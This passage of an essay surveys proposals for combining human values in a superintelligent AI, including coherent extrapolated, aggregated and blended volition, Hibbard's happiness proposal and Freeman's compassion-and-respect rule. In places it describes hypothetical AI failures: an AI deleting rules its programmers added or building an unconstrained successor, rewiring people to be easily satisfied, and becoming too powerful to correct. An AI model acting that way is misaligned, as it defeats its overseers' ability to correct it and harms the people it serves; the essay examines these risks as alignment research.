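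This removes the need for brain scans. Researchers could ask people questions, observe how they respond to moral dilemmas, and gather values from sources such as Wikipedia and social media. Goertzel and Pitt mentioned that in 2007 the New Zealand Police invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki. They criticized most of the Internet for helping like-minded people find one another, limiting arguments to 140 characters, and giving people search results that suited their existing views. They wanted long, civil exchanges between people around the world who would not normally meet, early enough to shape the goals of the first powerful AGIs, and admitted that this was a significant challenge.

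They also suggested that an AGI could moderate these discussions, or could make routine decisions from a profile of each person's beliefs and consult people directly on contentious issues. Using profiles would again require some prediction of what people want. If the AGI misjudged which issues were contentious, it might never ask people about issues where their profiles were wrong.

### Taxis in Taiwan

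Goertzel thought people could try a simplified CAV straight away, using agents controlled by OpenCog or even simple programs with goals and beliefs written in logic. The villagers' table is roughly this kind of calculation, done by hand. The 2012 paper reports no experiment with a simplified CAV, but it describes the goals of OpenCog's virtual agents at the time, which included maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. It says the developers had not chosen these goals specifically to make the agents friendly.

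A public consultation in Taiwan came closer to CBV. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the civic technology network g0v ran a four-week survey in the summer of 2015 about regulating Uber, as part of a project called vTaiwan. About 3,000 people took part. Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, used the phrase "coherent blended volition" for vTaiwan in the title of a 2016 post. The shared phrase doesn't show that the organisers were following Goertzel's design.

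The survey used Pol.is, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but can't reply to one another. Nishio, in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, gives translated excerpts from Tang's account. Participants began in four groups, which soon merged into two. One group wanted the city of Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, while the other often preferred Uber even when there were plenty of taxis. Because the site showed the most widely approved statements first, people started to write statements that both groups could support. One of these, which received 95% support across all groups, asked the government to use the opportunity to make the taxi industry improve, so that drivers and passengers would enjoy the same quality of service as with Uber. The points of consensus helped set the agenda for a public meeting that August.

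This is encouraging because people who disagreed found common ground themselves, without a machine predicting it for them. But the statement about taxis that 95% of them agreed with was one that someone could support whether they wanted to ban Uber or legalise it. People can sometimes find a popular blend by leaving out the question that divides them. The website also partly influenced what they agreed about. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the same debate, examines how users, moderators and algorithms formed and reformed the issue over time. The choice of algorithm is therefore another free parameter, and most participants in such a survey would have no say in it.

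### What CAV and CBV inherit

Leaving out the extrapolation solves some of CEV's problems. Researchers can check a model of Fred's present values by asking him, and the AI doesn't have to decide in what order an imaginary Fred should learn things. But it still has to decide what Fred wants now. His hatred of Steve conflicts with his principles, so he may hold two different gobses. Goertzel suggested counting only the gobses that people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude people in a rage, and teaching people to reflect before the AI consults them. These ideas are sensible, but they bring back a standard for when Fred is at his best, though a far more modest one than CEV's.

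CAV will also nearly always produce an answer, even among people with almost nothing in common, because some gobs must score highest. Goertzel and Pitt criticise CEV for assuming that humanity's wishes will converge, though Yudkowsky did not assume this. CAV gives the AI something to do when those wishes diverge, but its answer may then have little support. In the unweighted version of the villagers' example, the best consistent set agrees with one villager on every statement and disagrees with each of the others on two of the three. The AI could report how low the winning score was and refuse to act below some minimum, but the programmers would have to choose that minimum, as they would for CEV.

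Neither coherent aggregated volition (CAV) nor coherent blended volition (CBV) settles whose values count. If CAV gives every mind equal weight in its average, a trillion copies of Dr. Evil would pull the result towards his goals and beliefs. Under CBV, he could send the copies to join the discussion. Infants and chickens can't take part in a discussion, and they have few beliefs to include in an average.

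Goertzel wanted CAV to evolve along with humanity, which would answer his complaint that CEV works out how people would mature instead of letting them mature themselves. But an AI with great power over people that keeps updating its goals to match their values could improve the match by making them more alike. Yudkowsky saw the same danger in a machine built to satisfy preferences. The programmers could avoid this danger by calculating CAV once and never updating it, but then it would not evolve with humanity.

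Goertzel later studied the related question of how an AI's main goals could change gradually while it rewrites itself. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he proposed some mathematical approaches but doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem in a general and realistic way. By then he was also friendlier to CEV. He still found it imprecise, but thought AGIs that refined their values in close collaboration with diverse communities would approximate it fairly well.

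The biggest drawback of leaving out the extrapolation is that CAV may keep people's present prejudices. Goertzel conceded that it would probably inherit more of humanity's "bad" aspects than CEV. If someone had run CAV in a slaveholding society in 1800, the evidence criterion would have counted against slaveholders' false claims about the people they enslaved. It would have done much less about their indifference to those people's suffering, because indifference isn't a factual belief that evidence can refute. If most of the population shared that indifference, average similarity would have favoured keeping it. Under CEV, the outcome would at least depend on whether the slaveholders would have outgrown it.

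CBV might have done better if the organisers had let enslaved people take part, since they would hardly have agreed that a blend which kept them enslaved contained enough of their own view. But the slaveholders could also have rejected any blend that freed the people they enslaved. Goertzel and Pitt ask each side to recognise the essence of its own view in the result, and they don't explain what should happen when the essence of one side's view is what should be abandoned.

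## What other ways of combining human values were proposed?

Unlike Goertzel, who wanted an AI to start from what people want and believe, Bill Hibbard wanted it to start from how happy they are. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, published three years before Yudkowsky's essay, Hibbard (2001) suggested that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines learned into a far more intelligent one, as its basic emotions. He preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

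### Adding up happiness

Because a smile is weak evidence of how someone's life is going, Hibbard (2005) proposed in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* that the AI look for expressions of long-term life satisfaction. The AI would give the long term enough weight that it would not pander to people now and make them miserable later. He thought that letting people express their own well-being respected their freedom more than measuring it with any formula would.

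The AI still needs a formula for combining one person's happiness with another's. Hibbard warned in 2001 against maximising the average, because an AI could raise it by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the AI to act like a mother who gives the most attention to the child who needs it most. In 2005, following a principle from John Rawls, he proposed maximising the happiness of the least happy, partly to protect minorities from majorities that want to oppress them. In a June 2006 message, he allowed averaging if unhappiness counted for more than happiness.

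These rules can disagree. In an invented example, the AI rates happiness from −10 to 10. If the village keeps its hunt, Fred is at 8, Steve at 6 and Susie at −4. If the hunt stops, Fred and Steve are at 2 and Susie is at 3. Under a plain average, the hunt continues, by 3.3 to 2.3. If unhappiness counts double, the hunt's average drops to 2 and the hunt stops. It also stops if the AI puts the least happy person first. But if unhappiness counts one and a half times, the hunt continues, and Hibbard doesn't say what the multiplier should be.

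Hibbard would keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness, so that the AI has no reason to kill unhappy people. This works for an average, because Susie's death would lower her score from −4 to −10. Under the rule about the least happy person, however, the lowest score is −10 once anyone has died, whatever the AI does, so the rule gives it no reason to help the living. Hibbard saw that inconsolably unhappy people might have this effect and said the AI should avoid it, but he didn't notice that his treatment of the dead guarantees it. The AI could avoid the problem by moving on to the next least happy person whenever it can't help the least happy one.

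Hibbard wanted democratic politics to decide such questions, with laws and international treaties to regulate what intelligent machines value.

### Does CEV come to the same thing?

In his December 2005 critique, Hibbard argued that CEV was much like his own proposal once a confusion about prediction was cleared up. He reasoned that any intelligent machine predicts the future to get what it values, so extrapolation belongs in a theory of intelligence, and a theory of friendliness only has to say what the machine should value. He thought CEV even echoed the extra weight his proposal gave to unhappiness, presumably in its rule that made vetoes easier than commands. He saw an important difference in that his AI would keep interacting with people.

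Hibbard is right that an AI needs no special theory of friendliness to foresee that Fred will be disappointed by an empty box. But CEV also depends on what Fred would want after fifty years of growing up, which he may never have. Those wishes are hypothetical rather than a forecast of his actual future, and being intelligent doesn't give an AI any reason to act on them.

The two proposals can therefore disagree even if both AIs predict perfectly. In Goertzel's example, Fred might marry Susie, live happily with her for the rest of his life and never learn that she reminds him of his mother. Hibbard's AI would help him marry her, but Yudkowsky's might not.

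### Tiny smiley faces

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's plan would be fatal. On SL4 in May 2003, he told Hibbard that quintillions of microscopic mannequins would satisfy an AI that valued happy faces and voices. The AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. In the 2006 draft of a book chapter, he changed the example to molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy.

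Hibbard first answered that intelligence enriches simple values. A baby loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, then comes to understand her as a person. Hibbard valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This describes how humans usually develop, but doesn't explain why a machine would do the same. In 2006, Hibbard added that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradicted each other, because an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

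Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell them apart, but he doubted that it would *classify* them as people do. In his example, programmers train an AI with three human smiles as positive examples and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. It later encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles, three tiny smiley faces and several galaxies. "Human smiles are good" fits the training examples perfectly, but so does "anything shaped like a smile is good". The examples are logically consistent with all 262,144 ways of sorting the 18 new things into good and bad. The programmers have one of these in mind, but a cleverer AI would not necessarily choose it.

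Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't rely on correcting the AI when it went wrong. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, he said, so nobody would have occasion to teach it not to. By the time it could, it would give people's frowns very little weight compared with all those smiles.

Hibbard had already given up hard-wiring in his 2004 design, which he quoted in his defence. In that design, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another set learns how to make those people happy. Hibbard argued that because humans agree almost unanimously about what a human is, an AI rewarded for agreeing with them will learn that a smiley face isn't one.

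Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI built to Hibbard's design might prefer tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" to real human agreement. The design is also circular, which makes this worse. If the AI mistakes a speaker for a person, it counts the speaker among the people it recognises, and the speaker's agreement then helps to confirm the mistake.

Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, raised a simpler objection in June 2006, that the AI could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise this as life satisfaction, which involves things such as love, meaningful work and good conversation, and that the AI would understand the term as people do. He asked why it would do something that Powell could see people wouldn't want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared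 only about what makes them happy.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) changed his mind and took a view close to Powell's, that his AI would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. If Fred wants to be chief, for example, the AI might make him content to carry the spears. Fred would have a long, active and sociable life and would sincerely call himself satisfied. The AI would have recognised his satisfaction correctly, so better recognition could not prevent the problem. Hibbard still rejected the claim about smiley faces but called it "moot".

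Yudkowsky was therefore right that the proposal was dangerous, but his most memorable example distracted from the fault that Hibbard eventually acknowledged. Yudkowsky had himself warned in 2004 that a machine built to satisfy preferences might alter them.

Hibbard's complaint that CEV relies on recognising screams still has some force, because CEV's programmers would also have to make their AI care about the person screaming. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that his argument about classification leads towards CEV if one asks how he would have labelled the training examples had he known more or thought faster. Those labels might be better, but many different rules would still fit them.

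### Writing the values down

One idea was to specify what people value first, so that an AI wouldn't need to learn it. A participant in the 2010 LessWrong discussion of CEV associated this idea with Wei Dai, who had written about specifying volition rigorously before building an AI. It was a tentative suggestion that people should consider specifying values "manually".

A written specification would let people read the AI's goal before switching the AI on, and would avoid the problems of extrapolating anyone's volition. But its writers would have to decide in advance how much weight to give one person's wishes against another's, and they might get it wrong. Yudkowsky had designed CEV to keep programmers from making that kind of decision.

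Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites a survey of psychology by Muehlhauser and Helm, who concluded that people can't accurately write down their own values. In one experiment, people chose between photographs and later had to explain a choice they had not made. Many readily gave reasons. The experiment is good evidence that people misreport why they chose something, but weaker evidence that they can't say what they value, since someone who invents a reason for liking a photograph may still be sure that he doesn't want to be tortured.

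Hibbard compares values to language, which has too many special cases to capture in rules, and concludes that statistical learning would probably work better. In machine translation, systems that learn from examples have since largely replaced hand-written rules, which supports his point about language. But people can't read learned values as they could read a specification, so this approach loses the main advantage of writing the values down. It also brings back the problem of the young AI, which, as Hibbard notes, has to be powerful before it can learn human values.

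### Letting people negotiate

The participant in the 2010 discussion who preferred "expressed" to "extrapolated" volition wanted people to negotiate their differences with help from an AI. An opponent said he would lose, because most people had different values from his and no more reason to give way to him than CEV would. He replied that differing values are "the raw material of negotiation" and that the real barrier is misunderstanding.

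He has a point when people care about different things. Suppose Susie would give up to seven baskets of grain a year to end the hunt, and Fred and Steve would each accept three. If she gives them between six and seven baskets in total, split evenly, all three are better off. Each villager only has to compare the deal with what happens without one, so nobody has to measure Susie's distress against Fred's enjoyment, a comparison that CEV, CAV and Hibbard's average all need in some form.

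Negotiation avoids the comparison by making the outcome depend on people's resources. If Susie has only two baskets, the hunt goes on, even though she hates it just as much. The outcome also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the hunt continues by default, Susie has to pay to stop it, but if it stops by default, Fred and Steve have to pay her to let it resume. Where a superintelligence has control, the default is whatever it does while people negotiate, which its programmers would have to choose. As under CBV, infants and hens would need someone else to speak for them.

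### The alternatives in "Troubles with CEV"

A 2012 LessWrong series collected objections to CEV and other proposals. *Troubles with CEV Part1* announces six alternatives. *Troubles with CEV Part2* lists seven entries but says that one, Vincent Wiegel's advice on building artificial moral agents, is not exactly a substitute. Three others are ways of giving a machine morals rather than ways of combining people's values: fixed rules, "bottom-up" methods that rely on moral feedback or simulated evolution, and a hybrid of rules and training. The series recommends the hybrid for further research. It rejects moral feedback alone with an argument similar to the smiley-face argument, in which an AI fills the universe with particles that vibrate just enough to say "I'm happy ten".

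The remaining three do combine people's values. One is Phlebas's plan to extrapolate only the values of Nobel Prize winners. Another is to extrapolate from desires that the programmers write down, in case the AI can understand language but can't read brains. This was a good guess, since language models now handle text far better than any machine reads values from a brain scan. The post doesn't say which desires to write down or how to combine them. The statements could also come from everyone instead of only the programmers, which would be fairer.

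Relying on text makes it harder to know what people mean. The post describes an AI extrapolating the wishes of three Catholics, a Muslim and two atheists, who all use the word "god". The AI could make their wishes look more coherent by giving the word a single meaning, but that would misrepresent some of them. A commenter replied that this would backfire if the AI had enough information about each person. If one person means Spinoza's god and most people mean "a hairy thunderer", treating the two as the same would make nonsense of what the first person says elsewhere. An AI could probably avoid this mistake if it had a library of someone's writing, but it might not if it had only a page of their written desires.

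### Compassion and respect

*Troubles with CEV Part2* calls the last proposal, by Tim Freeman, the most thorough alternative to date. Freeman described an algorithm, with idealised code, that infers what people want from their behaviour. He admitted that no one had yet understood his paper without his explaining it to them personally.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. If Fred reaches for box A, he may believe the diamond is in it, or he may just like the box. In the message *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman says that the AI considers many explanations of a person's beliefs and that the simplest tend to dominate. The AI then pursues the person's desires using its own beliefs about the world. If it decides that Fred wants the diamond and knows the diamond is in box B, it should hand him box B. Freeman's AI corrects people's factual mistakes, as CEV does, but it doesn't ask what they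 would want if they were wiser.

To combine people's desires, Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, counts gains and losses separately:

value of an action = Σ (compassion × gain to each person helped) − Σ (respect × loss to each person harmed)

If compassion and respect are equal, the AI would take a knife worth 5 to Fred and give it to Steve, to whom it is worth 6. Freeman notes that it would treat internal organs the same way. If respect is far greater than compassion, the AI does almost nothing, because nearly every action harms somebody slightly. Freeman guessed that respect should be about ten times as large as compassion. The AI would then value taking Fred's knife at 6 − (10 × 5) = −44 and leave it with him.

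Freeman wanted the ratio as high as possible while still giving the AI a reason to prevent most violent crime. Stopping a mugger counts as harming him, so the rule protects victims less the more their attackers enjoy hurting them. If the mugging would cost the victim 100 and gain the mugger 5, stopping it is worth 100 − 50 = 50, and the AI intervenes. If the mugger would enjoy it enough to gain 20, stopping it is worth 100 − 200 = −100, and the AI does not intervene.

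In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, the blogger Peter (2007) complained that Freeman adjusted parameters to match present intuitions. For example, Freeman worried about whether the AI would pay the grocer. Peter thought that if property rights are good for people, the AI would discover this from their desires, and if they aren't, it might find something better. That is a reasonable answer about grocers, but it doesn't tell the AI how much Steve's gain should count against Fred's loss. The AI may learn how much each of them wants the knife by watching them, but that won't tell it whether taking the knife is fair.

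Freeman also had trouble with discounting the future. If the AI discounts the future by 10% a year while the economy grows by 20%, waiting always does more good by the AI's own measure. After ten years, the same money would do more than twice as much discounted good, and the AI would have the same reason to wait again.

### Separate domains

Russell Wallace, who wanted CEV to have an escape clause, proposed a plan called Domain Protection, which would divide the future into separate domains so that people who couldn't agree would not have to share one set of arrangements. In the November 2005 exchange on SL4, Wallace said his plan and CEV might be closer than they looked. He accepted that an AI needs to interpret what people want, since a genie that follows orders literally can kill them, but said his real difficulty was with the collective part of CEV.

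Wilson thought CEV and Domain Protection were quite different. He classed Domain Protection with plans that set permanent rules. He thought such plans were generally a bad idea because no human could think the rules through well enough, but he conceded that Domain Protection might form part of a workable hybrid. He said that CEV with Wallace's escape clause would amount to Domain Protection with everyone starting in the same domain.

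Separating people into domains with their own rules suits those who mainly want to be left alone, but not those who care about what happens in other domains. Children born in a domain would also not have chosen to live under its rules.

### The proposals side by side

CEV and CAV appear first in the table, followed by their rivals.

| Proposal | What it starts from | How it combines people's values | What happens when people conflict |
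|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | Predictions of what people would want if wiser | Acts on wishes that agree, counting their strength as well as the number of people | Holds back unless agreement is strong enough, but a majority can prevail |
| CAV | Goals and beliefs that people hold now | Looks for one set that is consistent, compact, close to people's own and supported by evidence | Chooses the best-scoring set, even if many people disagree with it |
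| Hibbard's happiness proposal | Expressions of long-term life satisfaction | Gives extra weight to unhappiness, or puts the least happy first | Favours the worst off, with democratic politics settling the rules |
| Values written by hand | A specification written before the AI exists | Leaves the choice of rule to the authors | Follows whatever the authors decided in advance |
| Negotiation | Wishes that people state | Helps people reach deals they accept | Depends on bargaining power and on what happens without a deal |
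| Nobel Prize CEV | Predictions of what prize winners would want if wiser | Works like CEV within a small group | Leaves everyone else dependent on the group's goodwill |
| Written desires | Statements by the programmers | Extrapolates from the text, by a rule still to be chosen | Offers no rule |
| Freeman's compassion and respect | Desires inferred from behaviour | Adds up gains and subtracts losses, with losses counting about ten times as much | Harms one person to help another only if the gain is about ten times the loss |
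| Domain Protection | Permanent rules set by the designers | Keeps different ways of life apart instead of combining them | Lets people who disagree live in separate domains |

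## How did the Singularity Institute revise its case?

In 2004, Yudkowsky had defended CEV by himself, mostly to readers of a mailing list. In October 2009, three visiting fellows of the Singularity Institute, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, published two short papers in the proceedings of a computing and philosophy conference at the University of Tokyo. They wrote for researchers in "machine ethics", the field that tries to make artificial agents behave ethically, and asked what any ethical AI would need, not whether CEV in particular was right.

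### Which theory should the machine follow?

Some of those researchers wanted to base artificial agents on consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, replied that philosophers have proposed many versions of it, with "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. Suppose, as an invented example, that a village can stay at 100 people with a happiness of 8 each, or grow to 200 with a happiness of 5 each. Growth raises total happiness from 800 to 1,000 but lowers the average. A programmer who tells an AI to maximise happiness must choose between the total and the average, and decide whether to count animals and how much to discount the future. Ten such decisions with two options each would give 1,024 versions of consequentialism.

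They also compared a machine that implements a moral theory with a person who professes it. Someone who believes in maximising happiness usually has other motives too, such as loyalty and disgust, and may refuse to do something terrible that the theory recommends, whereas a machine with only the theory would do it.

They concluded that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology, which studies how people actually make moral judgements. This falls short of CEV, because programmers could study people's judgements and still write the rules themselves. But CEV does need the premise that an AI's values should be sought in people's minds. The argument also counts against CEV, which has free variables of its own, such as how much agreement is enough and in what order Fred should learn the facts.

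Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, explained why the choice of values matters much more for a superintelligence than for other artificial agents. Much of the field assumed that artificial agents can't redesign themselves and will stay less powerful than humans, and that people can test them in realistic conditions and improve them gradually under supervision. None of these assumptions has to hold for a superintelligence. A robot that people can switch off has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, but an AI that could get its way by force would have to value humanity's goals for their own sake.

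Shulman and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the writer Gary Drescher. A "situation-action machine" follows a rule for each situation, while a "choice machine" compares possible outcomes and picks the action that leads to the best one. For example, a machine with the rule "ring the bell when you see a wolf" does nothing about a bear, but a machine that values the villagers' safety rings the bell for both. Shulman and colleagues wanted a superintelligence to be close to a choice machine, with values that "fully reflect those of humanity", because it would meet situations its designers never imagined.

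CEV is an attempt to supply such values, though the paper doesn't mention it. The paper's argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion. An AI free to remake the world may need all of humanity's values, but one that does a single limited job and then stops might need far fewer. Yudkowsky himself later preferred to start with a limited AI.

### From one proposal to a class of methods

Tarleton returned to the subject in 2010 with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*. He credited Yudkowsky with the idea but summarised it much more generally. In his summary, people should build an AI that discovers what goals they would want it to have if they reflected, instead of programming it with a particular moral theory. The approach is "meta-level" because it gives the AI a way to answer moral questions instead of the answers. For example, programmers would tell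 the AI how to find out what the villagers would want on reflection, instead of telling it to stop the village hunt.

Tarleton compared this approach with other methods for creating "artificial moral agents" and described what was still "underspecified and uncertain". His summary doesn't mention people growing up together or having an equal vote, so a designer could change either and still follow the same general approach.

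Roko Mijic had drawn up a similar outline by March 2010, when Goertzel responded to it. He listed five properties:

- The AI takes its goals from human minds while it is running.
- It corrects people's factual beliefs.
- It is a singleton.
- It works out what people would want after reflection.
- It combines the preferences of many people.

CEV and Phlebas's plan to extrapolate only Nobel Prize winners both fit this list. Goertzel's CAV nearly fits too, because it favours well-supported beliefs and can give priority to people's reflective views. His main disagreement was about the singleton. The list is a useful description of a field of research, but it is so broad that it nearly includes CEV's best-known rival, and a programmer could learn very little from it about what to build.

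Treating CEV as one of many methods answers objections to its details. If a rule for averaging Fred's future selves gives absurd results, programmers can use another rule. When Thomas Cederborg showed that a random draw would give fanatics too much power, Yudkowsky could drop the draw and still keep extrapolation.

Coherent extrapolated volition is harder to test because a defender can answer each objection with a different version. For example, requiring more agreement protects minorities from persecution but makes it easier for a few people to block a cure for ageing. To answer both objections, a defender has to describe one version that avoids both problems.

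Critics can still test the whole class by attacking something its members share. Any method that counts people needs a rule for whether Dr. Evil's trillion copies are people. As Hibbard objected, any AI that learns its goals while running must have some other goal before it has learned them.

### The genie that does what you say

Muehlhauser and Helm made the Institute's fullest academic case in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They mostly explained why other approaches fail, and introduced CEV near the end as one of a family of "ideal preference" theories.

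"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" describes an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles from the reader, and enforce them throughout the universe, for ever and to the letter. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. If the reader has no principles ready, it adopts the first coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it.

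Muehlhauser and Helm expect a superintelligence to be dangerous in the same way. If its goal were to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If its goal were to satisfy people's desires, it might find it easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. People's present desires often contradict one another, and satisfying one person can mean disappointing another, but the desire to lie on the ground could be satisfied for everyone at once. Hibbard acknowledged much the same fault in his own proposal that year.

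They think fixed rules would do no better. Rules that programmers add separately from the AI's goals are obstacles to those goals, so the AI might delete them or build another machine without them. If programmers make the rules part of its goals, they have to define words such as "harm" and "human". Defining harm as pain, for example, leads back to the problems with pleasure.

An AI could instead learn ethics from examples, but it might learn something other than what its programmers intended. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story about an army that trained a neural network to recognise tanks in a forest. The network did well until the researchers took new photographs. In the originals, the tanks had appeared on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but an AI can make this kind of mistake. Muehlhauser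 and Helm conclude that programmers must specify an AI's goals explicitly for it to be safe.

This is a strong argument against handing unlimited power to a machine with a simple goal, but a weaker one against moral theories in general. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they haven't shown that every theory would fail. They name thirteen they have no space to examine, including virtue ethics and several kinds of utilitarianism, and invite readers to test them.

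The genie example also assumes that an AI would take instructions literally. Language models usually interpret "don't harm anyone" much as people do, without being given a definition of harm. As with the smiley faces, the danger comes more from the AI's goals than from how it interprets instructions.

Muehlhauser and Helm never applied the same test to CEV. A literal genie that had to do "what people would want if they knew more" would need an exact account of how people learn and change. Nobody had written one, so CEV also failed their requirement that goals be explicit.

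### Looking for values in the brain

Muehlhauser and Helm use psychology to argue that people can't simply write their values down. Besides the experiment in which people explained choices they hadn't made, they describe a patient whose surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of his brain. Researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, and he got up. When they asked him why, his left hemisphere, which hadn't seen the word, answered that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

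They also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, or a bad smell too faint to notice, affected people's moral judgements. Other researchers later failed to replicate some findings of this type, so the evidence is weaker than the chapter suggests. If such effects are real, they also make extrapolation harder, because a smell could influence which arguments Fred accepts along the way.

Muehlhauser and Helm also drew their most practical suggestion from brain research. Economists struggle to infer a person's values from his choices because the choices are inconsistent. But the brain seems to have more than one system for valuing things. One repeats whatever worked before, and another predicts the results of an action and plans accordingly. The planning system may have fairly consistent values that don't always show in behaviour because habit sometimes overrides it.

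Suppose Fred knows that the animals have moved to a new hunting ground, but out of habit he still walks to the old one on seven days out of ten. A method from 2004 treats inconsistent choices as random errors around a person's true preferences, so it would probably conclude that Fred prefers the old ground. Muehlhauser and Helm would use neuroscience to identify those seven trips as habit and set them aside. They would then treat the other three trips as evidence that he wants to find animals.

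This might well help an AI understand what Fred wants now, and they call it only a preliminary step towards extrapolation. They suggest that people who understood their own brains would side with their planning system. That is plausible in the hunting ground example, but Fred also plans to murder Steve, and some of his kindness may be habit, so an AI that kept only his planned goals could make him worse.

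They add in a footnote that Arrow's theorem is a severe problem only for methods that use rankings, and that the brain represents preferences as quantities. Sen's result still applies, because the quantities in Fred's brain and Susie's may not be on the same scale.

### What they left open

After rejecting the alternatives, Muehlhauser and Helm argue that an AI should use the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. People already wish to change some of their desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Anthony, a sociopath, wishes he wanted to help others. These cases are easy because both people would welcome the change, while CEV's critics were more worried about a sociopath who wouldn't want to change.

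The Singularity Institute argued that extrapolating people's values would allow moral progress, whereas an AI with fixed values might stop it. It added that people's values might become simpler and more alike. For example, if Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, learning that neither exists might bring their wishes closer together. But the institute gave no evidence that values generally become simpler with knowledge, and someone who learns a lot about animals may end up caring about more things.

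They then list what nobody yet knows:

- which method of extrapolation to use, and why;
- whether a human brain contains values that lead to a unique final set;
- whose values to extrapolate, and how far they would converge;
- whether a computer could do the calculation, and do it without unacceptable harm;
- how to give the result to an AI, and make sure it keeps those values as it improves itself;
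- how much an imperfect extrapolation would matter.

Muehlhauser and Helm consider the condition that people "had grown up farther together" especially vulnerable. They accept that the questions about CEV, nearly all of which critics had been raising since 2004, are difficult, and they assign them to philosophers, economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers. CEV had become a research programme, which is easier to defend than a plan but promises less.

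The programme was at an early stage. In 2011, after a couple of months of research on CEV, Muehlhauser had posted a reading list, *Beginning resources for CEV research*. It named three sources on CEV itself: Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, his posts on the nature of morality, and Tarleton's paper. Much of the rest was background reading on subjects such as how the brain produces motivation. The list was only a starting point and left out Hibbard's and Goertzel's criticisms, but seven years after the essay, a researcher starting work on CEV had little to read about it from its supporters.

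### Which critics did they answer?

Muehlhauser and Helm answer few critics by name. They reply to J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher who thought that machines might be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit less crime. They answer that a machine's ability to achieve its goals has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain this pattern. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson among those who want machines to follow rules, and reject his approach along with the others.

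They cite Hibbard only for a 2012 paper on how to define an AI's goals, which they treat as support, and don't discuss his attacks on CEV. They list Sobel among philosophers who wrote about ideal preferences without mentioning that his 1994 article called full-information theories unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson took up Sobel's objections the year after the chapter appeared.

The chapter cites nothing by Goertzel. The Institute has no known published reply to *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, although Muehlhauser interviewed Goertzel in 2012. Some of the chapter's arguments would apply to CAV, especially the warning against building people's present values into a superintelligence. Goertzel had already conceded this weakness and wanted CAV to change as people did, so a direct reply would have had to explain why that wasn't enough.

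### A goal for a later AI

After 2012, the Institute wrote more about how to build an AI that would reliably pursue any goal at all. In a recorded *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser compared this to writing autopilot software, where engineers choose a design that lets them guarantee limits on the system's behavior. Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda for the Institute, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, devoted about five pages to reliable designs and two to specifying values. This emphasis fits Yudkowsky's view in 2004 that choosing the goal was not the hardest part.

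Yudkowsky later rewrote the case for CEV himself in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page last updated in August 2023. He asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. These conditions no longer include growing up together, which Muehlhauser and Helm had thought vulnerable. He concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, the same difficulty that arose with Fred's hatred and his ideals.

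He now presents CEV as something that people who disagree about morality could accept in advance. He suggests that two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron could agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence. The comparison shows why people might agree on a method more easily than on an answer. But an electron has a mass whichever method the physicists use, and it isn't clear that humanity has an extrapolated volition independent of the method used to extrapolate it.

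Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about what to do if people's wishes don't cohere. In 2004 he would have accepted, after a short search, that humanity didn't seem to want anything. He now says that if the wishes don't cohere anywhere, the programmers probably chose "a silly way" to define extrapolation and should rethink it. He reasons that there must be some way to help a large group of people, such as giving pizza to those who are starving.

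The pizza example makes Yudkowsky's new answer sensible, but it also means that a complete failure would count against the programmers' version and not against CEV. He sees this danger and, in a note on an earlier copy of the page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

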